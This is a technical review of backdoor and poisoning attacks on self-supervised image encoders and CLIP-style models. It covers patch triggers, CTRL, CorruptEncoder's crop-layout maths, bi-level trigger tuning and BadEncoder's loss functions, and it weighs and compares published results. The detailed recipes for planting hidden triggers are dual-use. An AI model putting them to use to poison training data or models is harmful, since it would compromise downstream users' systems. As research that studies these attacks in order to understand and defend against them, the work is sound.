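With MoCo v2, patching every image in the target class (1% of the data) produced an average of 1,683 errors, or about 34% of the test images from other classes. Patching half of them produced 461. With 0.05% of the data patched, or about 65 images, the poisoned model was almost indistinguishable from a clean one.

The researchers also patched all the Rottweilers in the full ImageNet. This again poisoned about 1,300 images, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. The number of patched images mistaken for Rottweilers rose from 52 to 1,013, about 2% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images. The same number of poisoned images had much less effect in a dataset ten times as large, but dilution may not be the only reason, because the full dataset also has ten times as many classes, including many similar breeds. The five classes most often assigned to patched images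 were all dogs, including Rottweiler.

### Does the patch have to appear in both views?

Another possible explanation for the backdoor is random cropping. Sometimes one view of a poisoned image includes the patch and the other does not. Training then pulls the patched view towards a plain view of a Rottweiler, which might teach the encoder to associate the patch with Rottweilers.

Saha and colleagues tested this idea by controlling the views in MoCo v2. For each poisoned image, they made one view from the patched version and the other from the clean original, so the patch could never appear in both. The average number of errors fell from 461 to 52, compared with fewer than 30 for a clean encoder. To check whether the encoder had just failed to learn what the patch looked like, they then added patched images from random classes, with the patch allowed in both views, and the average was 47.

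Mismatched views alone therefore don't explain this attack. A likely reason is that both views in the experiment still showed the dog. The encoder could match them by the dog, and ignoring the patch would make that easier.

The result changes when the patched picture contains no dog. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) trained encoders to match a patched picture of something unrelated with a clean picture from the target class. The patch was the only reliable link between the two, and the backdoor worked on at least 96% of test images with each of four view-matching methods. This version required control of training, but attacks such as CorruptEncoder need only poisoned pictures, composed so that random crops produce pairs like these.

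### Methods that do not match views

If matching views plants the backdoor, encoders trained on other tasks should resist it. Saha and colleagues compared six methods. MSF extends BYOL by also pulling a view towards the nearest neighbours of its partner. Jigsaw and RotNet are older methods that do not compare views. A Jigsaw network predicts the order of an image's shuffled tiles, and a RotNet network predicts how far an image has been rotated. The table gives the number of patched test images, out of about 4,950, that poisoned models wrongly put in the target class.

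| Method | Training task | Average over ten targets | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | match views | 1,442 | 289 to 3,682 |
| MSF | match views and neighbours | 830 | 14 to 2,520 |
| MoCo v2 | match views, separate other images | 461 | 96 to 1,480 |
| Masked autoencoder | rebuild hidden parts | 82 | 13 to 291 |
| RotNet | identify the rotation | 63 | 13 to 154 |
| Jigsaw | order the tiles | 58 | 5 to 88 |

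Clean models averaged about 15 to 60 errors, depending on the method. On average, therefore, the attack had a large effect only on the three view-matching methods, though not for every target. For example, with Rottweilers as the target, MSF made 15 errors before poisoning and 14 afterwards.

The contrast fits the proposed mechanism, but it has other possible causes. Classifiers built on Jigsaw and RotNet were only about 20% accurate on clean images, compared with 50% to 60% for the view-matching methods. An encoder that recognises Rottweilers poorly has little to associate the patch with. The masked autoencoder was accurate enough, at 64%, but it used a different architecture, and the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on clean labelled images instead of training only a probe. They acknowledge that this may have weakened the backdoor.

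In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) removed that difference by keeping the encoder frozen. They trained masked autoencoders on 20 ImageNet classes and patched 90% of the images in the target class, or 4.5% of the data. They tested on images from STL-10, a ten-class collection of small photographs. One patch per patched image gave a success rate of 29%, compared with 15% for a clean model. Nine copies per image raised the rate to 98%.

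Shen and colleagues attribute the weak result with one patch to masking, which often hides the patch during training. With nine copies, some are likely to remain visible. Masked autoencoders are therefore not immune, and an encoder can learn a trigger without matching views. But the attack needed far more conspicuous poison. Nine patches of 50 by 50 pixels would cover about 45% of a 224 by 224 pixel image if they did not overlap.

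It was also unreliable. Plain white patches failed, and one coloured pattern worked on 63% of STL-10 images but on none from the original 20 classes. It mostly failed on a second model, which predicts coded descriptions of the hidden parts. With nine patches, the rate on STL-10 was 16%, against 13% for a clean model.

### CTRL spreads the trigger over the whole image

A patch is easy to see, and a crop can cut it off. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the CTRL attack, which avoids both problems with a faint pattern that covers the entire image. As in the patch attack, the attacker adds the pattern only to images of the target class.

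To make the pattern, the attacker separates an image's colour from its brightness, because people notice small changes in colour less. A standard transform then describes the colour information as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The attacker strengthens a few of these waves and converts the result back into an image. The strengthened waves repeat across the image, so almost any crop still contains them, and they also survive flips and moderate colour changes. Conversion to greyscale should remove them, but Li and colleagues converted only one view in five during training.

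The main tests used a poison rate of 1% and three view-matching methods, SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. SimSiam, like BYOL, trains without non-matches. On CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, 500 poisoned images gave success rates of 62% to 85%. With SimCLR, 250 poisoned images still gave a success rate of nearly 50%. Success rates were 42% to 84% on CIFAR-100 and 20% to 39% on ImageNet-100, with its images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Both of these datasets have 100 classes, so a poison rate of 1% is equivalent to poisoning the whole target class.

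In these tests the trigger was twice as strong on the test images as on the poisoned training images. An attacker can do this because the pattern only has to escape notice in the training data. Li and colleagues also report a success rate of 99% on CIFAR-10, but there the trigger was five times as strong at test time.

### How invariance carries the trigger

A view-matching encoder is useful because it gives nearly the same embedding to an image before and after cropping or recolouring. Li and colleagues argue that this invariance is also what makes it vulnerable, and they use a simplified model to explain why. Let x be an ordinary image of the target class, r the trigger and x* the poisoned image. The model assumes that the encoder f mixes their embeddings in proportions set by a number α between 0 and 1:

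$$f(x^*)=(1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,f(r)$$

A plus sign marks a second view. The similarity between two views of the poisoned image is then:

$$\begin{aligned}\langle f(x^*),f(x^{*+})\rangle={}&(1-\alpha)^2\langle f(x),f(x^+)\rangle+\alpha^2\langle f(r),f(r^+)\rangle\\&+\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[\langle f(x),f(r^+)\rangle+\langle f(r),f(x^+)\rangle\right]\end{aligned}$$

The first term compares the object with itself, the second compares the trigger with itself, and the last compares the object with the trigger. Suppose α is 0.5 and the encoder already matches objects with objects and triggers with triggers perfectly. The first two terms then add up to 0.5. If the object and trigger have unrelated embeddings, the last term is zero and the total stays at 0.5. Training pushes the total towards 1, and the only way left to raise it is to bring the trigger's embedding closer to the object's.

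From this model, Li and colleagues derive a lower limit for the average similarity between target-class images and a picture of another class that carries the trigger:

$$\alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

Here ε is the largest gap between 1 and the similarity of two matching views. If ε is 0.1, an α of 0.5 guarantees a similarity of at least 0.4. At an α of 0.05 or 0.95, the lower bound is slightly below zero, so it doesn't guarantee a positive similarity. This suggests that a trigger can be too weak or too strong.

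The model leaves out that real encoders are usually trained on embeddings scaled to length one. With that scaling, two views that contain the object and trigger in the same proportions could match perfectly even if the object and trigger had unrelated embeddings. The equations therefore show how the connection could arise, but do not prove that it must.

Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They added the trigger to 1,000 test images and, for each one, found the 100 clean views with the closest embeddings. As they strengthened the trigger, the share of these neighbours that came from the target class rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack's success rate followed the same course, with a delay. In a model trained with labels, success rose to about 100% and stayed there. That model put triggered images and the target class in separate clusters but gave both the same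 label, whereas in the self-supervised model the two groups overlapped.

### Which attack is stronger?

Li and colleagues found CTRL much stronger than the patch, but Chen, Gui and colleagues found the opposite when they reran both attacks. The ranges below cover three view-matching methods in the first study and four in the second.

| Study | Dataset | Poisoned images (rate) | Patch | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
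| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | 33–53% | 62–85% |
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet-100, 64 pixels | about 1,300 (1%) | 6–10% | 20–39% |
| Chen, Gui and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | about 2,500 (5%) | 40–69% | 11–22% |
| Chen, Gui and colleagues | ImageNet-100, larger images | about 650 (0.5%) | 34–70% | 0.1–5% |

Blurring explains much of the disagreement. View-matching training commonly blurs images, but Li and colleagues did not. Blurring smooths away fine patterns such as CTRL's waves but has much less effect on a large coloured patch. When Chen, Gui and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10, CTRL's success rate rose to between 40% and 81%, about as high as the patch attack's.

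Image size also matters. Li and colleagues shrank the ImageNet-100 images so much that a 50-pixel patch would have nearly filled each one, so they used a smaller patch, such as 5 by 5 pixels. They say the original patch attack succeeds at most 2% of the time on ImageNet-100, but the counts from Saha and colleagues imply averages of 9% for MoCo v2 and 29% for BYOL.

The patch is a more credible threat than CTRL for large photographs and training that includes blur, though anyone who looks at the poisoned images can see it. CTRL is much harder to spot, but its best results depend on small images and on training that leaves out blur, a common alteration.

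### Newer encoders

These experiments are small by current standards. Most used ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and none used a training set larger than ImageNet's 1.3 million images. DINOv2 and DINOv3, Meta's widely used self-supervised encoders, are large transformers trained on far more data. They are trained both to match views and to predict hidden patches, so results for either task alone may not apply to them.

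*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, November 2026) shows that DINOv2 can hold a backdoor. The researchers altered the released model directly, then trained all of it further on clean data, as a user might. Afterwards, the trigger switched about 40% of images from other classes to the attacker's class, on both tissue slides and aerial photographs. The attacker in this test is a dishonest model supplier, so the result does not show how many poisoned web images would produce the same behaviour during DINOv2's original training.

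## How can unlabelled poison be made more effective?

Saha and colleagues' patch attack needs hundreds of pictures of the target class, and the patch has no effect in a view that crops it out. The attacker also picks the patch's pattern without considering how the victim will train. Later attacks address these weaknesses by designing the poisoned picture around random crops, choosing suitable images without labels, or tuning the trigger in a simulated training run.

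### Joining two pictures

Random cropping can also help the attacker. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) uses it for targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to mistake one particular photograph of a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The attacker collects pictures of speed limit signs, called reference images, and joins each one to the stop sign photograph, side by side or one above the other. When training takes two random crops of a joined picture, one may show the stop sign and the other the speed limit sign. The crops form a positive pair, so training pulls their embeddings together.

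The attacker in this study had 50 reference images and knew nothing about the victim's data, network or loss. In the main tests, the researchers added 500 joined pictures (1%) to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and trained encoders with SimCLR. They then trained classifiers on clean labelled images from other collections. Each trial paired a randomly chosen image with a randomly chosen wrong class. The attack succeeded in eight of ten trials on the everyday photographs of STL-10, nine of ten on faces with or without masks, and five of ten on satellite images. With only ten trials, eight successes could reflect a true success rate from under 50% to well over 90%.

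The poison changed the embeddings as intended, raising the average similarity between the chosen image and the reference images from 0.18 to 0.69. Blending the two images into one, an approach from semi-supervised learning, raised the similarity only to 0.46 and succeeded in five STL-10 trials.

The attack also depends on how well the later classifier recognises the attacker's target class. In a separate test on STL-10, the attack always succeeded for most target classes but only 11% of the time for dogs. The classifier recognised just half of ordinary dog pictures, so an image moved close to them was often not labelled as a dog.

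Targeted poisoning takes many more poisoned samples when there are no captions. Carlini and Terzis sometimes needed only three poisoned pairs among 3 million to make CLIP misclassify a chosen photograph. Liu and colleagues report success in seven of ten trials on the full ImageNet with mask detection as the later task, but at the same 1% rate, which implies about 13,000 poisoned images. They did not test how few would be enough at that scale.

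### Where to put the object and the trigger

CorruptEncoder applies the same idea to backdoors. In *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) cut an object of the target class out of its photograph and placed it on an unrelated background, with the trigger some distance away. The attack works through pairs of crops where one shows only the object and the other shows the trigger without the object. Using many backgrounds keeps the encoder from associating the trigger with the scenery in the original photograph.

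The chance of getting such a pair depends on the layout. To calculate it, the researchers assume that both crops are squares with sides of length s, and that s is equally likely to take any value up to S, the shorter side of the picture. Let p₁(s) be the chance that a crop lies inside the object, and p₂(s) the chance that a crop contains the whole trigger without touching the object. The overall chance is:

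$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

Each of the two chances is a ratio of areas. In a picture b_w wide and b_h high, the upper left corner of a crop can lie anywhere in a rectangle of b_w − s by b_h − s. For the crop to stay inside an object o_w wide and o_h high, the corner has to lie in a smaller rectangle, so for crops no larger than the object:

$$p_1(s)=\frac{(o_w-s)(o_h-s)}{(b_w-s)(b_h-s)}$$

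For example, a picture 400 pixels wide and 200 high might have an object of 200 by 200 pixels at its left end and a 40-pixel trigger in the middle of its right half. The top-left corner of a 120-pixel crop can lie anywhere in an area of 280 by 80 pixels. The crop is entirely inside the object if the corner lies in one 80-by-80 part of that area, so p₁ is 80/280, or 29%. The crop contains the trigger and none of the object if the corner lies in another 80-by-80 part, so p₂ is also 29%. The chance of both, p₁ × p₂, is about 8%.

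If the trigger is 20 pixels from the object instead of 80, most crops that contain the trigger also touch the object. The suitable area shrinks to 20 by 80 pixels, and the joint chance falls to 2%. If the picture is 800 pixels wide, many crops miss both the object and the trigger, and the chance is 1.4% even with the trigger in the middle of the free space. If the picture is only 300 pixels wide, a 120-pixel crop no longer fits beside the object.

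Averaged over all crop sizes, the chance is 0.3% for a width of 300 pixels, 2.2% for 400 and 0.6% for 800. The two crops can also swap roles, which doubles these figures. Training repeats the draw many times, so with 650 poisoned pictures and 200 passes over the data, the 400-pixel layout would produce about 5,800 pairs that match the trigger with the object.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues proved that the best layout has the object in a corner and the trigger in the middle of the remaining space. When the two are side by side, the picture should be exactly as high as the object. They calculated numerically that it should be about twice as wide as the object, and the attack was also most successful at that width in their experiments. Training without random crops reduced the success rate from 90% to 2%, which supports the explanation.

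The attacker needed three reference objects, compared with about 650 target-class images for the patch attack. The researchers added 650 poisoned images, or 0.5%, to a 100-class subset of ImageNet and trained encoders with MoCo v2. Classifiers using these encoders put 72% to 96% of test images with the trigger in the target class, depending on the classification task. A version of PoisonedEncoder with a trigger reached 44% to 77%.

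Having so few reference objects also makes the attack fragile, because it fails if the later classifier does not recognise them. An improved version, CorruptEncoder+, uses a fifth of the poisoned pictures to join a reference image to another picture of the target class, which keeps the reference objects close to the rest of their class. With five extra reference images and the same total amount of poison, the success rate on pet photographs rose from 72% to 94%.

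### Suppressing the rest of the picture

If an attacker pastes a trigger onto a photograph of a panda, the encoder may still respond mainly to the panda. Chen, Gui and colleagues argue that a strong backdoor has to suppress the image's other features as well as link the trigger to the target class.

Let u be the embedding of a target-class image, scaled to length one, and v the embedding of the picture with the trigger. Split v into a part of length α in the direction of u and a remainder v⊥ at right angles to it. When α is positive, the similarity of the two embeddings is:

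$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}$$

If α is 0.6 and the remainder has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving the remainder raises the similarity to 0.83, although the part in the direction of the target class stays the same.

One version of the Noisy Alignment attack mentioned earlier gets this effect from poisoned data alone. It puts the trigger in the middle of a complete, unrelated photograph and sets that photograph directly beside one of the target class. A crop with the trigger now usually shows part of the unrelated photograph too. Training matches it with a crop from the target class, so the encoder learns to ignore the unrelated content when the trigger is present.

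With 650 poisoned pictures in ImageNet-100 (0.5% of the images), the backdoor worked on 65% to 97% of test images across four view-matching methods. At 0.2%, or about 260 pictures, it still worked on more than half. But the main tests used as many reference images as poisoned pictures, so this attacker had to collect far more target-class material than CorruptEncoder's three objects.

Similar methods work on models trained with captions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues put a trigger in half of their poisoned images and an object of the target class in the other half, and wrote captions naming the class for all of them. The second half teaches the model what the class name means, which helps when the class is rare in the clean data. In a set of 500,000 captioned images with few Rottweilers, 500 poisoned pairs gave a success rate of 57% for that class, compared with 0% for Carlini and Terzis' method.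 Chen, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a SigLIP model on poisoned pairs, and the backdoor worked 99% of the time. SigLIP's sigmoid loss therefore does not prevent backdoors by itself, but because this test used fine-tuning, it does not show how much poison full-scale pre-training would need.

### Choosing images without labels

All these attackers know which pictures show the target class. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who doesn't know this, such as someone who offers an unofficial copy of a specialised medical dataset. This attacker can put a patch on up to M images, but has no labels and lacks the expertise to create them. Patching random images achieves little, so the attacker has to find images that mostly share a class.

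The simpler of the two methods is clustering. The attacker runs all the images through an existing self-supervised encoder and sorts the embeddings into groups with K-means, a standard algorithm. Large groups tend to mix several classes, so the attacker takes the smallest group with at least M images and patches M of them at random. This method can be unreliable because K-means starts from random positions. On CIFAR-10, it usually found a group consisting mostly of one class, but in some runs the most common class made up only about 20% of the chosen images.

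The contrastive method avoids this randomness. For every image x, the attacker ranks the other images by how similar their embeddings are to that of x, and calculates a score:

$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i(x)-\sum_{i=M+1}^{2M} s_i(x)$$

Here s_i(x) is the similarity between x and its i-th closest image. The attacker finds the image x with the highest score and patches the M images closest to it. A high score means these M images are close to x and the next M are much further away.

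Suppose M is 2. An image whose four closest neighbours have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 1.2. Another image, with similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, has closer neighbours but scores only 0.1, because it belongs to a larger group that the patch would only partly cover. On ImageNet-100, leaving out the second sum reduced the most common class's share of the chosen images from almost 100% to 39%, and the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 2%.

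On ImageNet-100, the attacker patched about 700 training images (0.6%). Across four training methods, the contrastive method succeeded on 50% to 74% of test images, compared with 12% to 40% for clustering. On CIFAR-10, with 2,700 poisoned images (6%), neither method was consistently better. The contrastive method also reached 55% with DINO and 70% with MoCo v3.

Labels would have improved the success rate only slightly in one of these tests. When the researchers patched images from a single known class of ImageNet-100 and trained with SimCLR, the success rate was 75.0%, compared with 74.5% for contrastive selection. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where the rates were 95% with a known class and 88% with contrastive selection.

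Without labels, however, the attacker cannot choose the target class, so Wang and colleagues measured success for whichever class received the most triggered images. The attack would suit someone who wants to disable a model on demand, but not someone who needs it to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. It also requires access to the whole dataset, so someone who can only post pictures on the web could not use it.

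### Tuning the trigger to the training

View-matching training helps link a trigger to the target class, but it also spreads different images apart. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* that this spreading weakens the link when many images carry the same fixed pattern. Blurring and colour changes can also damage the trigger, as blurring does with CTRL.

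Their answer is to rehearse the victim's training. A small network g, with adjustable parameters ψ, takes an image and adds a faint trigger, changing each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attacker also trains a stand-in encoder f, with parameters θ, on data that includes images altered by g. The aim is:

$$\max_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sim}\big(f_{\theta}(t_1(g_{\psi}(x))),\,f_{\theta}(t_2(x_r))\big)\right]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_b}\left[L(x;\theta)\right]$$

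In this formula, x is an ordinary image, x_r is an image of the target class, and t₁ and t₂ are random alterations such as cropping and blurring. D_b is the poisoned dataset, and L is the ordinary training loss. The problem is called bi-level because one optimisation contains another. The best trigger depends on the encoder, which itself depends on the trigger.

Solving it exactly would require training a new encoder after every small change to the trigger. Instead, the attacker alternates between training the stand-in for a few steps and adjusting g for a few steps to move triggered images closer to the target class. The attacker occasionally restarts the stand-in so that the trigger does not become suited to only one encoder.

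The attacker does not need to know the victim's method or network. The researchers used SimSiam for the rehearsal and tested the trigger on SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded 85% to 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 (500 poisoned images) and 96% to 99.8% of the time on ImageNet-100 (1,300 poisoned images). Adding blur to the victim's training left the rate on ImageNet-100 at 99%. The rehearsal made a large difference on CIFAR-10, where success dropped to between 17% and 72% when the researchers tuned the trigger without training the stand-in on poisoned data.

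Sun and colleagues describe the target-class images as unlabelled, but the attacker has to know what they show. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026), which examines whether similar poison could secretly mark a dataset's origin, states that the attacker has labels for this subset. The subset was also large on ImageNet-100, where it contained all 1,300 images in the target class.

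A more serious objection is that much of the effect may not come from poisoning. When Chen, Gui and colleagues reran the attack on CIFAR-10, it succeeded about 99% of the time, but the same triggers also fooled clean encoders 80% to 90% of the time. The tuned pattern apparently resembles the target class closely enough to fool an encoder that has no backdoor. Subtracting the clean encoders' rate left only 9 to 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 23 to 47 on ImageNet-100. Sun and colleagues report a rate of only about 10% for clean encoders on CIFAR-10, which is no better than chance, so the two studies disagree on the baseline needed to measure the poison's contribution.

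*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) tunes a trigger to differ from the colour changes used in training, so that the encoder does not learn to ignore the trigger along with those changes.

### Can the attacks be ranked?

The table gives each attack's main results. All the ImageNet rows use 100-class subsets.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Training data | Poisoned images (rate) | Success |
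|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEncoder | 50 target-class images | CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | 5 to 9 of 10 chosen images |
| CorruptEncoder | 3 target-class objects | ImageNet subset | 650 (0.5%) | 72–96% |
| Noisy Alignment | about 650 target-class images | ImageNet subset | 650 (0.5%) | 65–97% |
| Contrastive selection | the whole dataset and an encoder, but no labels | ImageNet subset | about 700 (0.6%) | 50–74%, for a class the attacker cannot choose |
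| Bi-level trigger | 1,300 target-class images and a simulated training run | ImageNet subset | 1,300 (1%) | 96–99.8% |

These figures can't be used to rank the attacks. PoisonedEncoder changes how a model classifies one unaltered image, while the other attacks need a trigger in the test image. The bi-level attack used twice as much poison as CorruptEncoder and hundreds of times as many target-class images. CorruptEncoder's range covers different classification tasks with one training method, while the ranges for the three attacks below it cover different training methods.

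Chen, Gui and colleagues came closest to a common test by running several attacks on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images each. Noisy Alignment succeeded on 65% to 97% of test images, the bi-level trigger on 32% to 78% before any correction for clean encoders, and CorruptEncoder+ on 20% to 55%. But Noisy Alignment is their own attack, and they gave it many more reference images than CorruptEncoder+ used.

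Training length may explain part of the gap between the two CorruptEncoder results. Chen, Gui and colleagues trained for 300 passes over the data, compared with 200 in the original MoCo v2 experiments. They found that the attack reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes and then often weakened, perhaps because later training spreads images further apart. An attack that looks strong in a short experiment could therefore be weaker against a victim who trains for longer.

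Even the simple patch gives inconsistent results. With MoCo v2 and about 650 poisoned images, Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured its success rate at 6%, while Chen, Gui and colleagues measured 51%. This difference is larger than many of the reported improvements from one attack to the next.

All these studies also measure success through a classifier trained on the encoder. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) points out this limitation and extends backdoor poisoning to models that group images without a separate classifier.

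## How does a poisoned encoder affect classifiers built on it?

A classifier inherits its encoder's backdoor even when its own training data and process are sound, according to *Mudjacking* (2024), a paper on repairing backdoored models.

### How the backdoor crosses over

A classifier built on a frozen encoder takes the encoder's embeddings as input. From labelled data, it learns which regions of the embedding space correspond to trucks and which to dogs, and it labels those regions correctly. But a poisoned encoder maps any image with the trigger into the region of the attacker's target class, so the classifier gives the image that class's label. The user's training data contains no triggered images, so the classifier can't learn from it to label them correctly.

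Suppose an encoder outputs just two numbers, a and b, and the user trains a linear probe to distinguish trucks, dogs and birds. Clean trucks have embeddings around (3, 0), dogs around (0, 3) and birds around (−3, −3). A probe could separate them by scoring a for truck, b for dog and −a − b for bird, then choosing the highest score:

| Input | Embedding | Truck | Dog | Bird | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
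| dog photograph | (0.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 | −3.0 | dog |
| same photograph with the trigger, clean encoder | (0.6, 2.4) | 0.6 | 2.4 | −3.0 | dog |
| same photograph with the trigger, poisoned encoder | (2.8, 0.3) | 2.8 | 0.3 | −3.1 | truck |

A softmax gives dog a probability of 88% in the first row and truck a probability of 92% in the last. Every row uses the same probe, which classifies ordinary photographs correctly.

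The triggered embedding does not have to resemble that of a real truck. A linear probe divides the whole space among its classes, so it would classify even an embedding of (20, −5) as a truck. Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, plotted the embeddings from one well-known backdoored encoder and found that those of triggered images were far from those of clean ones. This separation may help a defender but does not stop the attack.

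### When it fails to cross

The attacker gets the intended error only if the user's task includes a class near the target region. If the probe only distinguishes dogs from birds, the embedding (2.8, 0.3) scores 0.3 for dog and −3.1 for bird, so the trigger makes the probe classify birds as dogs, an error the attacker did not choose. The same problem arises with language models. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), the attacker ties each trigger to a fixed output vector instead of a known class, and cannot tell in advance which label it will produce. The attacker therefore plants several triggers with different vectors to reach as many labels as possible.

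An attacker who wants a particular error therefore has to guess what the encoder will be used for. Jin and colleagues assume their attacker can anticipate the type of task and the target class well enough to collect some suitable images. They do not claim their backdoor transfers to unrelated tasks.

The attack also depends on the encoder staying close to its published state. If the user freezes the encoder and trains only the probe, triggered images stay in the attacker's target region. If the user trains the encoder too, those images can drift out of it. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He et al., 2022) reports that one backdoor's success rate fell from 99.8% to 12.7% after a single pass of such training, though some later attacks are designed to survive it.

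Finally, the trigger has to survive the user's preprocessing. If the user's program crops away the corner that holds the patch, the dog photograph keeps its embedding of (0.5, 2.5). In experiments on ordinary classifiers, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) reports that even a slight change in a trigger's position or appearance can sharply reduce its effect. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) proposes a defence that exploits this weakness by altering the geometry of each image before classifying it.

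### BadEncoder: changing the encoder directly

BadEncoder, an attack by Jia and colleagues, is designed to carry over from the encoder to the classifiers built on it. The attacker modifies the encoder's weights, which requires far more control than adding data to someone else's training set.

The attacker starts with a clean encoder f and produces a poisoned version f′. This takes a trigger e, a collection D of unlabelled "shadow" images, and one or more reference inputs, which are ordinary photographs of the target class. The attacker needs neither the user's data nor any control over the user's training. For a single target class with r reference inputs x₁ to x_r, the attack has three losses:

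$$L_0=-\frac{1}{r\,|D|}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sum_{x\in D}s\big(f'(x\oplus e),\,f'(x_j)\big)$$

$$L_1=-\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}s\big(f'(x_j),\,f(x_j)\big)$$

$$L_2=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s\big(f'(x),\,f(x)\big)$$

Here |D| is the number of shadow images, x ⊕ e is a shadow image with the trigger added, and s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. Minimising L₀ pulls the embeddings of all triggered images towards those of the reference inputs. With L₀ alone, the encoder could move both sets of embeddings to some unrelated place, so L₁ keeps the reference embeddings where the clean encoder puts them. L₀ and L₁ together make up the effectiveness loss. L₂, the utility loss, keeps the embeddings of clean images unchanged so that classifiers stay accurate.

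The attacker minimises L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are normally 1. In the main experiments, the attacker trained the encoder for 200 more passes over 50,000 shadow images.

Jia and colleagues began with small SimCLR encoders trained on CIFAR-10 or STL-10. The trigger was a 10-by-10-pixel white square in the corner of a 32-by-32 image, covering about a tenth of its area. They froze each encoder, trained a small neural network on top of it with clean labelled data, and added the trigger to all the test images. Across six combinations of encoder and later task, the classifiers assigned 95% to 99.7% of these images to the target class.

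This count includes images that already belong to the target class, so it should be compared with the rate for clean encoders. That rate was 2% to 12% for traffic signs and everyday objects, but 38% to 46% for house numbers, where the target was the most common digit. Accuracy on clean images mostly changed by less than one percentage point. For house numbers it rose by about ten points, perhaps because the extra training incidentally made the encoder better at handling these cluttered pictures.

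Each loss was necessary when the later task was STL-10 and the target class was trucks. The complete attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. Without L₀ the success rate was 9%, about the same as with a clean encoder, and without L₁ it was 59%. Removing L₂ lowered the classifier's accuracy from 76% to 50%. It also lowered the attack's success rate to 9%, because the damaged classifier no longer recognised the reference truck.

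The attacker does not need the original training data. When the shadow images were 10,000 photographs of food, the attack still succeeded on 98% of STL-10 images, 93% of traffic signs and 85% of house numbers. One encoder can also carry several backdoors. An encoder poisoned with a differently coloured square for each of the three tasks misdirected classifiers for all of them, with success rates of 93% to 100%.

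### The choice of reference photograph

BadEncoder depends heavily on the user's classifier recognising the reference input. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks from the web. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with the first, 11.6% with the second and 0.2% with the third, because the classifier misclassified the second and third. Using all three together restored the rate to 99.2%, so one good reference among several is enough. An attacker who cannot test the user's classifier would therefore benefit from using several.

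The same weakness may explain why two studies conflict. Jia and colleagues report a success rate of 98.5% for an encoder trained on STL-10 and used for a later task on CIFAR-10. Sha and colleagues ran the published BadEncoder code on the same pair of datasets and measured 0.2%, even with the encoder frozen. A clean encoder would put about 12% of triggered images in the target class, so the much lower rate suggests that the backdoor did group the images together, but in the region of another class. Sha and colleagues do not test this explanation and conclude only that the attack is not stable across datasets.

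### Encoders from Google and OpenAI

Jia and colleagues also attacked two released encoders, a SimCLR model that Google trained on ImageNet and OpenAI's CLIP. The trigger was a 50-by-50-pixel white square covering about 5% of the image. The shadow images were a random 1% of ImageNet's training set for Google's encoder and the CIFAR-10 training images for CLIP, whose training data is not public. Each attack used one reference input. Each pair of figures in the table compares the clean encoder with the poisoned one.

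| Encoder and classifier | Task | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered images put in the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, trained classifier | traffic signs | 76.5% → 78.4% | 5% → 98.9% |
| Google, trained classifier | everyday objects | 95.7% → 95.7% | 10% → 100.0% |
| Google, trained classifier | house numbers | 72.6% → 73.8% | 32% → 99.9% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | traffic signs | 82.4% → 82.1% | 5% → 99.3% |
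| CLIP, trained classifier | everyday objects | 97.1% → 96.7% | 10% → 99.8% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | house numbers | 70.6% → 70.3% | 21% → 100.0% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | traffic signs | 29.8% → 29.8% | 2% → 99.8% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | everyday objects | 94.6% → 92.8% | 10% → 100.0% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | house numbers | 11.7% → 11.2% | 54% → 100.0% |

A user who checked only accuracy on clean images would have little reason for suspicion. It fell by at most 1.8 percentage points, and it rose slightly for Google's encoder. The last row is weak evidence because CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on house numbers was barely better than guessing among ten digits, and over half of the triggered images fell into the target class even without a backdoor.

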